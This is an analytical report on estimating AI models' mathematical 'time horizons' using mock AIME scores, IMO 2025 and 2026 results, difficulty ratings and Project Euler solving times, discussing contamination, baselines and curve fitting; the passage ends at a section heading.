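Students' scores give some idea of how hard the OTIS mock AIMEs are. In 2024, 92 students submitted official answers, and Chen's list of top scorers includes 11 students with 10 or more. Chen (2025), in *OTIS Mock AIME 2025 Report*, gives 83 and 116 official entrants for the following year's two exams, on which the best scores were 14 and 13.

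A second issue is that Kwa's times rise smoothly with the question number, but the difficulty of the mock problems does not. Chen wrote that many students got the first problem of the 2024 exam wrong and that he should have put it later. Problem 10 was much harder than its position suggested. Problem 15 came last only because it needs a topic that school and contest courses rarely cover well, and the fastest testers solved it in well under 10 minutes. METR's scale assigns about an hour to problem 12, which the fastest tester solved in 3 minutes. The fastest time is weak evidence of the typical solver's time, but an order this unreliable adds noise to the assumed times, which flattens the fitted slope.

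Better data exist for these problems. Chen's team used a program called Probase, which gave volunteers one problem at a time and recorded their attempts and how long they took to solve it or give up. His reports include these statistics and the number of contestants who solved each problem. He warns against trusting the testing times too much, but the data would still allow a horizon based on how long people took and how often they failed, both of which METR had to assume.

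### Careless mistakes count as difficulty

The success adjustment treats every wrong answer as a sign that a problem is hard. On the AIME, which gives no credit for a correct method, many wrong answers are slips by people who understood the problem. *AI did well on the 2025 AIME*, an article in the Lemmata newsletter, describes a problem that required students to add 51 and 67 solutions from two cases. One solution belongs to both cases, so the answer is 117. Many students wrote 118, but the models did not make this mistake.

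Chen saw the same thing on problem 13 of his 2024 exam, where students who had found the right approach left out a factor of 2.

METR ignored failed attempts on its software tasks because many had causes that don't apply to AI models, and the same is true of some failures on AIME. If people fail a question 30% of the time and half of those failures are slips, only 15% of attempts fail through lack of skill, and the question's adjusted time would fall by about 18%. The effect is larger on harder questions. With a 90% failure rate on question 15, counting only half of the failures would raise the success rate from 10% to 55% and cut the adjusted time from 238 minutes to 43.

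Half is an arbitrary share, and it's probably too high for the last questions, which most contestants don't know how to solve. But dropping all failures would also be wrong, since it would rate a question that nearly everyone finds impossible at 24 minutes. The right length is somewhere between these two estimates, but METR's assumptions and Chen's counts of correct answers don't show which failures were slips and which were real.

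### Contamination

Old contest problems and their solutions are on the internet, so models may have been trained on them. *MathArena* tests for this by comparing each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to correct for differences in difficulty. For example, if the top 10% of contestants scored at least 9 one year and at least 10 the next, a model that moves from 9 to 10 has the same standing among contestants both years. If a model's 2024 score is higher than its 2025 standing predicts, it was probably trained on some of the 2024 problems.

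Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than their 2025 results predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored nearly 60 points higher. The gap was much smaller on the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, perhaps because it is less famous and less likely to be in the training data.

An excess of that size can badly distort a horizon. Raising a score from 10 to 12 out of 15 adds 13 percentage points and, on METR's assumed times, lengthens the horizon from 55 minutes to nearly two and a half hours. Contamination also exaggerates growth, because only models trained after the 2024 exam could have seen its problems. If the total scores in Kwa's check included the 2024 AIME, contamination would help explain why they gave faster growth than the mock exams.

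The 2025 exam was less contaminated, but a search with OpenAI's Deep Research tool found that 8 of its 30 problems had appeared online in a similar form. Most were easy problems that strong models would solve anyway, and *MathArena* concludes that the overlap doesn't affect the overall results.

METR's main AIME estimate is based on the mock exams, which *MathArena* did not test. Contamination could still affect them, because Chen published full solutions to the first exam in January 2024 and to the other two in February 2025, and some of the models in Epoch AI's data are newer than January 2024. The mocks are much less well known than the AIME, so the effect is probably closer to the small one on the Harvard–MIT contest.

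## The International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 and 2026

Wei's 100-minute figure refers to the IMO, which allows an average of 90 minutes for each of its six problems. AI models reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 exam and full marks on the 2026 exam. Neither result gives a time horizon in METR's sense.

### The 2025 results

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that their models scored 35 points out of 42. Both models got full marks, 7 points per problem, on the first five problems and no points on the sixth. The threshold for a gold medal was also 35 points, which 72 of the 630 contestants reached, according to the IMO's *Results*.

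OpenAI's model worked under the students' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no internet or other tools, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several lines of reasoning at once. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Google's systems had used specialised formal languages to solve four problems in 2024, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

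OpenAI did not enter the competition. It chose three former IMO medallists to mark each proof independently and accepted a score only when all three agreed. Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to the IMO's coordinators, the mathematicians who mark the students' papers, and they applied the same criteria as for students. According to Evan Chen, who has worked as a coordinator, coordinators first try the problem themselves, then discuss the possible solutions and write a marking scheme before they see any student's paper.

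Official markers check whether a proof is correct, not how the model arrived at it. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said that the organisation could not verify the companies' methods, how much computing they used, whether people had been involved or whether the results could be reproduced. Riehl also objects that AI models often generate many solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which she compares to several students working separately and handing in only their best answer.

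Her objection matters for a time horizon because a 50% chance of success depends on what counts as an attempt. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts would solve it about half the time if it made 32 attempts and could always recognise a correct one. Its horizon would be very different if all 32 were counted as a single attempt.

Epoch AI points out that each model could submit only one solution per problem, so it had to choose among any drafts without outside help. All five solutions were free of logical gaps. Epoch AI considers this reliability the main achievement, because no one can automatically check a proof written in ordinary language. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model recognised that it had no correct answer to the sixth problem.

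### What public models scored in 2025

*MathArena*, a project that tests models on new contests, ran publicly available models on the same six problems. The best scored slightly less than 40%, even though each model wrote 32 solutions for every answer it submitted and chose one by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Each model submitted four answers per problem.

Accounts of these results differ. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the third problem in at least one of its four answers and earned substantial partial credit on the fourth and fifth. Riehl writes that none of the five public models produced a completely correct solution. Either way, the public models were well behind the unreleased ones.

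Some of that distance came from the set-up rather than the model. A UCLA professor reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no further training, could solve five of the six problems if a program repeatedly prompted it to check and improve its work. Epoch AI warns that no one had verified this independently and that the professor had not registered the method in advance.

If we treat all six problems as 90-minute tasks and the share of points as a success rate, then with a slope of 0.6, a score of 40% gives a horizon of 56 minutes and solving five of the six problems gives 9.6 hours. If the UCLA result is right, the same model could have either horizon, depending on the program around it.

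The first problem was the easiest of the six for people, who can solve it by noticing that one line must cover a side of a triangle, but no public model solved it. The OpenAI and Google models did, using paragraphs of algebra instead of the one-sentence geometric argument. The third problem was harder than the first for people but easier for the models, because substituting prime numbers into the given condition leads almost directly to the solution. Human solving time can't predict AI success well on a test where the order of difficulty differs this much between people and models.

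### The 2026 results

The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai in July, with 666 contestants, seven of whom had perfect scores of 42. Two Chinese companies said that their models had also scored 42. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) names them as Huawei, with a system called Celia, and the social-media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), with a model called dots-note-3.0. Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) credits RedNote alone with the first perfect score by an AI model and adds that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of the company's three new models.

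Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems after the students had finished, that they had to submit solutions within a set time, and that the rules banned all human intervention. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that the ban covered hints, edits and choosing among several solutions, and that the companies had not published enough detail to compare computing resources or the number of attempts. The organisers marked the AI solutions separately from the students' papers. These descriptions come largely from the companies.

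Other perfect scores have weaker support. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for all four. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that the graders were AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude. *MathArena* considered automated proof grading inadequate in 2025 and used two human judges per solution. Automated graders may have improved since, but an Anthropic model grading another Anthropic model's proofs is not an independent check.

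| Model | Reported score | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| Celia (Huawei) | 42 | IMO organisers, according to press reports |
| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | blind graders, in a test by the software company Cline |

Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes running eight models on the six problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model that anyone can download, scored 30 points for 12 cents, one point above the 2026 gold threshold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much. Cline sells a tool for running such models, so it has an interest in the result.

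The USAMO gives better evidence on public models, because *MathArena* tested them on it in both years. On the 2025 exam, every model tested scored below 25%. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on that year's exam, as Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* (2026) reports. The next best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 74.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%.

Progress was faster than at least one expert expected. Alexander Wang, a three-time IMO gold medallist who competed in 2025, put the chance of a perfect AI score in 2026 at 50%, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

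### Why the scores don't give a horizon

Every IMO problem has the same nominal length, so the results can't determine the slope β, which has to be assumed. If a model solves five of the six problems, its estimated time horizon is 62 hours with a slope of 0.3, 9.6 hours with 0.6, and 3.8 hours with 1.2.

Six problems with one attempt each are also far too few for a precise estimate. If we treat the problems as interchangeable, five successes give a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 99.6% for the true success rate. With β at 0.6, that corresponds to horizons from 46 minutes to more than 800 hours.

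A perfect score on a single paper only just excludes a time horizon of two and a half hours. A model with that horizon and a slope of 0.6 would solve all six 90-minute problems about one time in twenty.

The students' results show that it is also wrong to treat the problems as equally long. The obvious correction is success-adjusted time, which divides a problem's 90 minutes by the fraction of contestants who solved it, but this gives very long times for problems that few contestants solve. Only six of the 630 contestants solved the sixth problem of 2025, which asked for the best way to tile a 2025 by 2025 grid, and 569 scored zero on it, according to TBPN Digest. Its success-adjusted time is 90 × 630/6 = 9,450 minutes, or 157.5 hours.

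The official average gives a rough figure for the other five problems. The IMO reports a mean score in 2025 of 43.77% of the maximum, or 18.4 points. The sixth problem contributed at least 0.15 of a point, which leaves at most 18.2 points for the first five, or 52% of the marks available on them. The share of contestants who solved a problem completely can't be higher than the share of its marks earned by all contestants. The first five problems therefore have an average success-adjusted time of at least 90/0.52 minutes, or nearly three hours.

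The 2025 exam thus had five problems at around three hours and one at 157 hours. The models solved the five shorter problems and failed the long one. A steep curve that crosses 50% anywhere between those times fits these results perfectly, so a horizon of four hours fits as well as one of 100. The total-score method still gives the following horizons.

| Assumed lengths of the six problems | Horizon with β = 0.6 | Horizon with β = 1.2 |
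|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes each | 9.6 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Five at 2.9 hours, one at 157.5 hours | 65 hours | 34 hours |

So the same five solved problems can mean a horizon of less than four hours or of more than a working week.

The figure of 157 hours also doesn't describe anything a contestant did, since everyone had four and a half hours that day for three problems. If the 624 who failed gave up on the sixth problem after 30 minutes on average, and the six who solved it took 170, contestants spent a total of 55 hours per solution. If all 630 spent 170 minutes on it, the total was nearly 300 hours per solution. The adjusted time doesn't measure how long one person would need, because a strong contestant might solve the problem after a full day and a weaker one might never solve it.

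The adjusted time also depends on which contestants one counts. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) lists the marks of the UK team, which came 16th, and the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* lists those of the South African team, which came 38th. Each team had six members. The table counts only complete solutions.

| Problem | Chen's hardness rating | UK: solved by | UK: adjusted time | South Africa: solved by | South Africa: adjusted time |
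|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 of 6 | 1.8 hours | 5 of 6 | 1.8 hours |
| 2 | 20 | 5 of 6 | 1.8 hours | 4 of 6 | 2.3 hours |
| 3 | 25 | 3 of 6 | 3 hours | 1 of 6 | 9 hours |
| 4 | 15 | 5 of 6 | 1.8 hours | 4 of 6 | 2.3 hours |
| 5 | 15 | 5 of 6 | 1.8 hours | 1 of 6 | 9 hours |
| 6 | 50 | none | no finite time | none | no finite time |

Six people are too few for a reliable solve rate, and these two teams don't represent the whole field, but they show how the method behaves. It gives the fifth problem a length of less than two hours with one national team and nine hours with the other, and it gives the sixth no length with either team.

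The 2026 exam doesn't remove this difficulty. Seven contestants solved every problem, so at least seven solved the hardest one, and its adjusted time was at most 90 × 666/7 minutes, or 143 hours. A model with full marks solved every problem, which gives a lower bound on its horizon. That bound depends on the assumed slope and on solve rates among teenagers who had only a few hours.

### Ranking problems by difficulty instead

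In 2025, Epoch AI put problems from different contests on a single difficulty scale that does not use minutes. It combined Art of Problem Solving's competition ratings, which run from 1 to 10, with Evan Chen's Math Olympiad Hardness Scale, which rates individual olympiad problems from 5 to 50. Art of Problem Solving, a company that trains students for contests, rates types of question, such as the last two on an AIME, so Epoch AI used Chen's ratings to separate easy olympiad problems from hard ones.

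Epoch AI then compared how often models solved the problems at each rating, using mainly *MathArena*'s results on contests from 2025.

| Rating | Problems | Best results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME questions 1 to 13 | several models above 95% |
| 6 | AIME questions 14 and 15 | GPT-5 at 69% |
| 7 | USAMO and IMO problems with a hardness of 5 to 15 | GPT-5 above 67%; the gold-medal models solved all three from the IMO |
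| 8 | USAMO and IMO problems with a hardness of 20 to 35 | the gold-medal models solved both from the IMO |
| 9 | USAMO and IMO problems with a hardness of 40 to 50 | none of three problems solved |

Epoch AI left out rating 1, which covers basic school word problems, and rating 10, which covers historically hard problems unsuitable for even the hardest contests.

The AIME was close to saturation by these figures. GPT-5 solved every problem at rating 6 at least once in four attempts, so Epoch AI attributes its 31% failure rate on them to unreliability rather than a lack of ability. But this group has only four AIME problems, so the 69% success rate is 11 of 16 attempts, with a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. As a check, Epoch AI looked at 15 harder problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, on which GPT-5 scored 78%.

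The evidence at rating 9 was also thin. One of the three problems came from the 2025 USAMO, another was the sixth problem of the 2025 IMO, and the third came from the 2024 IMO. Epoch AI gave the 2024 problem to the public version of Deep Think ten times, and it failed every time. Google reported that this version scored 61% on the 2025 IMO problems, compared with 83% for the stronger version that won gold.

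The finding also applies only to language models. Epoch AI notes that AlphaProof, Google's specialised system, had solved a problem with a hardness of 40 at the 2024 IMO, which is rating 9 on the combined scale. But Google's systems took two to three days over their four problems that year, so they did not work under the students' conditions.

The 2025 gold medals were weak evidence of the models' limits because of how the problems' difficulty was distributed. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 five problems had a hardness rating of 25 or less, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth was one of three problems rated 50 in that period. Official records are consistent with these ratings, as the gold threshold of 35, equal to five complete solutions, was the highest since 2005. A model that could solve problems up to a hardness of 25 and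 one that could solve problems up to 45 would both have scored 35. Google had already reported in May 2025 that Deep Think could solve a USAMO problem with a hardness of 30, so its IMO result did not show that it could solve harder problems than before.

By 2026, AI performance on problems rated 9 had improved. The average third or sixth problem on the USAMO is rated 9, and the easiest are rated 8. GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the 2026 USAMO, an average of 40 points out of 42. It must therefore have averaged at least 5 out of 7 on every problem, including the third and sixth, which are normally the hardest.

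The perfect IMO scores support the same conclusion. The gold threshold at the 2026 IMO was 29, six points lower than in 2025, so the exam as a whole was harder for people. The threshold doesn't show how hard the hardest problem was, though, and the exam may not have had a problem rated 50. Still, Epoch AI's finding that models solve no problems at rating 9 is out of date, and several of the best models now solve every problem on the IMO, an exam that used to separate them.

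This scale ranks problems well, but it can't replace a time horizon. A problem rated 8 isn't twice as hard as one rated 4, and the step from 8 to 9 needn't be the same size as the step from 5 to 6, so a doubling time for ratings would be meaningless. The ratings also can't be used to compare contest problems with software tasks or anything else outside contests. They depend on the judgement of a few experts, although Chen's ratings are widely respected in the olympiad community.

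Ratings and minutes both describe difficulty for people, which is a weakness when they are applied to AI models. The first problem of the 2025 IMO has Chen's lowest rating, 5, but none of the public models solved it.

### Is solving time a good measure of difficulty?

Daniel Litt, the University of Toronto mathematician quoted earlier, told Epoch AI in an interview that solving time isn't a great way to think about difficulty. The hour and a half that the best students have for an IMO problem gives only an upper limit on how hard the problem is.

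He gave two reasons for distrusting that number. A professional mathematician would take longer over many IMO problems than a trained contestant does, because professionals try things out and don't have the motivation of a contest. Contest problems also rely on a very limited set of techniques, whereas in research a mathematician can try anything, including writing a program to work out examples.

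The first reason concerns the human baseline. Olympiad contestants have spent years on problems of this kind, much as the maintainers in METR's software study already knew the code they were repairing. A horizon based on medallists' times is therefore shorter than one based on the times of capable professionals who are new to the problems, which METR used as its baseline for software.

The second reason is harder to correct for. If a model has learned the techniques that contests use, it may solve a 90-minute contest problem and fail a 90-minute problem that needs something else. Changing the baseline doesn't fix this, because both problems take the same person equally long. Extending a horizon from olympiad problems to mathematics in general therefore requires separate evidence.

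Litt's alternative is to judge a problem's difficulty after someone has solved it, from the structure of the proof. He acknowledges that once a model has found a proof, people may be tempted to say the problem wasn't very hard after all. Solving times that researchers collect before testing a model don't have this weakness.

Minutes can also be compared across subjects, and because they have a true zero, it makes sense to say that one task is twice as long as another or that horizons have doubled. Litt himself uses time to compare tasks. In a comment that Willison quotes, he compared the 1.5 hours that IMO competitors spend on a problem with the months or years that high-quality research takes, and in the Epoch AI interview he described the limits of AI using tasks that take a person six months. This works because the difference between 90 minutes and six months is far larger than any difference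 between a medallist and a professor.

It works much less well for comparing problems within one olympiad, because the differences between people are as large as the differences between problems, and the IMO publishes each contestant's marks but not how long they spent on each problem.

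## Project Euler: horizons from recorded solving times

Unlike the IMO, Project Euler records how long after a problem's publication each member first submits a correct answer. Until 2026, the site showed a table of the 100 fastest solvers for each problem. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) takes human solving times from these tables and fits METR's logistic curve to AI models' results on the same problems.

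Holmes and Schmitt's data cover 50 Project Euler problems published between May 2025 and April 2026, and 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, either on its own or inside an agent wrapper, which is a program that calls the model repeatedly, splits up the problem and retries. They excluded one configuration from all their fits because it had attempted only the seven problems that no model had solved on its own.

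### How the models worked

The attempts come from the MathArena project, which adds Project Euler's newest problem to its test every week. The site keeps its answers secret, so the team submits the models' answers there to check them. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), models can write and run programs in Python or C++, with a limit of two minutes per program and 200 tool calls per problem, and most models get four attempts at each problem.

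The limit on tool calls mattered a lot. MathArena at first allowed only 20 calls, which was enough for the models of September 2025. A few months later a user suggested that this was holding back some open models, and raising the limit to 200 lifted DeepSeek-v3.2 from 25% to 50%. In the study by Holmes and Schmitt, DeepSeek-v3.2 has a horizon of 22 minutes, while models that solved 42% and 15% have horizons of 18 and 5 minutes. With the old limit, DeepSeek-v3.2's horizon would probably have been between 5 and 18 minutes.

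Using new problems reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't remove it. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and some of the problems it attempted date from May 2025, so its training data could include discussions of them. The site's rules forbid publishing answers, which reduces this risk.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted only 28 of the 50 problems because MathArena stops testing a model on new problems once its developer releases a successor.

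### The clock starts at publication

Project Euler's recorded times run from a problem's release to its solution, so they include time when the solver isn't working. Someone who starts a problem when it is released in the evening, works for an hour, sleeps, and finishes in another hour the next morning gets a recorded time of about half a day. Someone who first opens it the following Saturday gets a recorded time of nearly a week, and may still make the top 100 if the problem is hard.

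*Some Reflections on Solving Every Project Euler Problem* (2025), a blog post by one of the eleven people who had then solved every problem on the site, gives an example of the difference between working time and recorded time. The writer solved a problem with the site's highest difficulty rating after about 12 hours of work over a weekend. If the problem had been new, the recorded time would also have included the nights.

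Holmes and Schmitt estimate the human solving time for each problem as the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers' times, because these people probably started soon after publication. A group of enthusiasts waits for each new problem. By this measure, the typical problem in the set has a human solving time of 26 minutes.

Using the fastest solvers introduces an error in the other direction. METR would ideally time the same group of qualified people on every task, but a top-five list includes only the fastest people on that problem. The baseline is therefore close to the best time any specialist achieved, and a competent programmer with a mathematics degree might need many times longer. This makes a four-hour horizon on this scale a much stronger claim than one measured against the AIME contestant METR had in mind.

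### The horizons

The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for every model except GPT-5.1 that set a new record at its release. None used a wrapper.

| Model | Problems attempted | Success rate | 50% horizon (90% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 15.2% | 0.09 hours (0.03 to 0.15) | 0.04 hours |
| o4-mini | 28 | 48.2% | 0.37 hours (0.26 to 0.54) | 0.18 hours |
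| GPT-5 | 28 | 58.0% | 0.56 hours (0.38 to 0.84) | 0.23 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 80.7% | 1.82 hours (1.21 to 3.05) | 0.74 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 88.3% | 2.57 hours (1.75 to 5.03) | 1.30 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 89.3% | 3.38 hours (1.77 to 9.25) | 1.27 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 88.8% | 4.28 hours (2.74 to 10.14) | 1.35 hours |

Holmes and Schmitt computed the intervals by randomly resampling the problems, much as METR does with its tasks. The intervals don't account for errors in the human times, which probably matter more.

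The intervals of the top three models overlap almost completely, so their order means little. Only three or four of the 50 problems have a human time above the horizon of any of these models. GPT-5.4 solved 47 of the 50 at least half the time, so its 50% horizon depends on a few hard problems. The 80% horizons depend on many more problems, and those of the top three models are within five minutes of each other.

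The set is close to saturation. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that by May 2026, MathArena had a correct answer to every Project Euler problem in its test because models now solved them regularly. GPT-5.5, which ranked first on all of MathArena's benchmarks that month, came too late for the study. A newer model could easily have a horizon too long for these 50 problems to measure.

The 80% horizons are between a third and three fifths of the 50% horizons. This corresponds to slopes from about 0.8 for GPT-5.4 to about 2 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI. The slopes for METR's software tasks are 0.54 to 0.69, so the models' success falls faster as human solving time increases on Project Euler than on software. If contest problems generally behave like those on Project Euler, the slope of 0.6 that METR assumed for MATH is too low, and its MATH horizons for the best models are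 too long.

### A doubling time from seven points

Between March 2025 and March 2026 the record time horizon rose from 0.09 hours to 4.28, a 47-fold increase in 345 days. Seven models set records, and a straight line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons gives a doubling time of about 75 days. Holmes and Schmitt present this trend as a description of their data, not a law of progress.

Much of the fast growth comes from the first point, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which succeeded on only 15% of its attempts and has an interval covering a fivefold range. Fitting the same kind of line to the other six models gives a doubling time of about 90 days, close to the three months that METR found on the mock AIME. This agreement is only limited support for either figure, because both would change with a different human baseline.

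### From the fastest solver to the fastest fifty

Holmes and Schmitt repeated their estimates using human times from the fastest solver, the fastest three, and so on up to the fastest fifty.

| Solvers included | Typical problem | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 minutes | 2.68 hours | 2.66 hours | 1.73 hours |
| 3 | 21 minutes | 3.50 hours | 3.06 hours | 2.16 hours |
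| 5 | 26 minutes | 4.28 hours | 3.38 hours | 2.57 hours |
| 10 | 37 minutes | 7.16 hours | 4.30 hours | 4.03 hours |
| 20 | 1.05 hours | 17.93 hours | 8.41 hours | 9.16 hours |
| 50 | 3.25 hours | 107.12 hours | 37.50 hours | 44.90 hours |

GPT-5.4's horizon grows 40-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, although the model's answers are the same in every row. The typical problem's solving time grows only about 12-fold. The horizon grows more because it lies among the hard problems, whose solving times increase far more than those of easy problems when more solvers are included. Fifty people may solve an easy problem on the day it appears. According to *Some Reflections on Solving Every Project Euler Problem*, fewer than twenty people, and sometimes fewer than ten, solve a hard one within 24 hours, and the fiftieth may need more than a week.

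Much of that extra time isn't work. A horizon of 107 hours is about four and a half days of elapsed time, which includes sleep, jobs and late starts, so it would be a mistake to read it as more than two weeks of full-time work.

Holmes and Schmitt prefer five solvers as a compromise. A single solver's time is very noisy, because one person may have seen a similar problem before, and a list much longer than ten inevitably includes people who started hours or days late. They don't claim that five is correct, and nothing in the data favors five over three or ten. GPT-5.4's horizon is 3.5 hours with three solvers and 7.2 hours with ten.

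Holmes and Schmitt argue that the estimates err on the low side. Their argument assumes that at least five qualified people start on every problem as soon as it appears and work without a break. The five fastest times would then be shorter than the times a wider group of strong solvers would need, so the model's horizon measured against the wider group would be longer. On this reasoning, the 2.68 hours based on the single fastest solver is the most cautious estimate for GPT-5.4. But they call the assumption substantial. It is most likely to fail on problems that appear while the best solvers are asleep or busy, because even the fastest times then include a late start.

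The baseline also affects the doubling time. When the list grows from five solvers to fifty, the typical problem becomes about 7.6 times longer and GPT-5.4's horizon 25 times longer. Holmes and Schmitt don't report the weaker models' horizons on the longer lists, but o4-mini's horizon is close to the length of the typical problem and would presumably also grow about 7.6-fold. The increase from o4-mini to GPT-5.4 would then be nearly 40-fold instead of 12-fold, and the doubling time over that period would fall from about three months to about two. A weaker reference person changes the AIME estimates in the same way.

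### AI among the human solvers

Holmes and Schmitt warn that some of the fastest recorded times on Project Euler may come from members working with AI, especially on the more recent problems.

Project Euler's staff judged the data more harshly. In a July 2026 notice, dated ten days after the study, they said they had removed the fastest-solver tables because cheats and members using generative AI had increasingly polluted the data. The staff had also used these times to rate the problems' difficulty. While looking for a replacement, they found that the times had "a definite bias for certain types of problems", and they warned members that some ratings would change drastically.

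If some of the five fastest solvers used AI, the recorded human times are too short and the models' horizons are underestimated. AI help would shorten the times for problems that AI can solve and leave the others long, so the "human" time would partly measure how hard a problem is for AI. The models' success would then fall more steeply as human time increases, which could account for some of the steep slopes. AI help could also hide some progress, because the newest models attempted the most recent problems, whose times are the most suspect.

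No one has published an estimate of how many of the times are affected. Timings from before capable AI models existed would avoid the difficulty, but older problems are more likely to be contaminated. The site now plans to show a mean completion time for its most skilled solvers and the share of members at each rank who have solved a problem. A future study could combine the two into something like success-adjusted time, although members who haven't solved a problem may never have tried it.

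### Agent wrappers

Wrappers lengthened the horizons considerably. GPT-5 had a horizon of 0.56 hours on its own and 1.44 hours in the Euler Agent wrapper. The horizon of xAI's Grok 4 Fast rose from 0.32 to 1.73 hours in a wrapper. Grok's gain is very uncertain because the wrapped version attempted only 19 problems, and the interval for its horizon runs from 0.82 to more than 100 hours.

At a doubling time of 75 days, GPT-5's gain equals about 100 days of progress in the underlying models. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after GPT-5, reached a time horizon of 1.82 hours without a wrapper.

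Holmes and Schmitt don't treat the comparison as a controlled experiment because the wrapped and unwrapped versions differ in the number of attempts, the tools and the problems covered. The most important difference is that the Euler wrappers can submit several answers within one attempt and get feedback on whether each is correct, while a model on its own gives one final answer without feedback.

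The wrapper probably gives GPT-5 something more than extra guesses, although feedback alone could explain the whole gain if the model's tries were independent. On its fitted curve, GPT-5 has about a 19% chance of solving a problem that takes people 1.44 hours. Three or four independent tries would raise that chance to 50%, the wrapped version's rate. But a model's tries are not independent, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

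This is not necessarily an unfair advantage, because people on Project Euler can also submit a wrong answer, learn that it is wrong and keep working, with no explicit penalty. In that respect, the wrapped models' conditions are closer to those of the human baseline, and the horizons without wrappers are too short for a like-for-like comparison. The AIME and the IMO give contestants no such feedback, so a single unchecked answer is the right comparison on those exams.

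Wrappers don't help every model equally. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports a test of four published wrappers around Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, on hard contest and research problems. One kept improving with more computing power, two gave modest gains that soon levelled off, and the fourth, built for a different model, did poorly.

### A constant chance of going wrong

Holmes and Schmitt also tested a simpler formula than the logistic curve. Suppose that in every minute of work there is the same small chance of a mistake from which the solver never recovers. To solve a problem, one must get through every minute without such a mistake, so the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the problem:

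$$p = 2^{-t/T}$$

Here T is the model's half-life, the problem length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a half-life of 4 hours solves 50% of 4-hour problems, 25% of 8-hour problems and 12.5% of 12-hour problems. The formula has one unknown per model, whereas the logistic curve has two.

Holmes and Schmitt cite some independent support for the idea from MATH², a benchmark whose problems each combine several skills from the MATH dataset. Models solved these problems about as often as one would predict by multiplying their success rates on the separate skills. For example, a model that solves 80% of problems on each of two skills would solve about 64% of the problems that need both.

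To test the formula, Holmes and Schmitt sorted each model's problems by human time, split them into six equal groups and computed the average success rate in each. If the formula holds, the six points should lie on a straight line when success is plotted on a logarithmic scale, starting at 100% for a problem of zero length. The usual measure of fit, R², is 1 when all points are on the line. The median R² across 22 configurations was 0.92, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.994. GPT-5.1 (0.47), GPT-5 (0.65) and Grok 4 (0.70) fitted worst, and Holmes and Schmitt have no explanation for why these three differ from closely related models.

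For GPT-5.4 the half-life is 4.07 hours, nearly the same as the logistic horizon of 4.28. The two curves predict the following success rates.

| Human solving time | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 85% |
| 4 hours | 51% | 52% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 32% |
| 24 hours | 2% | 11% |

The curves are almost identical up to the horizon and separate only beyond it, where the study has three or four problems. The data therefore can't show which curve is right, and the choice makes a large difference when judging whether a model has a realistic chance at a day-long problem.

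For weaker models, the exponential and logistic curves disagree even at times shorter than the 50% horizon. Under the exponential formula, the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon. GLM 5.1, a Chinese open model, has a half-life of 0.68 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of 13 minutes, but its logistic fit gives 25 minutes.

The high R² values are weaker evidence than they seem. Six averaged points often lie near a line, and the fit leaves out any group in which the model solved nothing, because zero has no logarithm. Leaving those groups out makes success appear to fall more slowly. The result also depends on the number of groups. GPT-5.4's half-life is 3.76 hours with five groups and 5.01 hours with eight. When Holmes and Schmitt stopped forcing the line to start at 100%, the median starting point was 106%, close to what the formula requires, but Kimi K2 Thinking's was 159%, which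 is impossible for a success rate.

Project Euler is also poorly suited to testing for a constant risk of error. Holmes and Schmitt point out that a problem usually depends on finding one good mathematical idea, after which there are few chances to make a mistake. Long proofs with many similar steps would be a better test.

### Gowers's proposal

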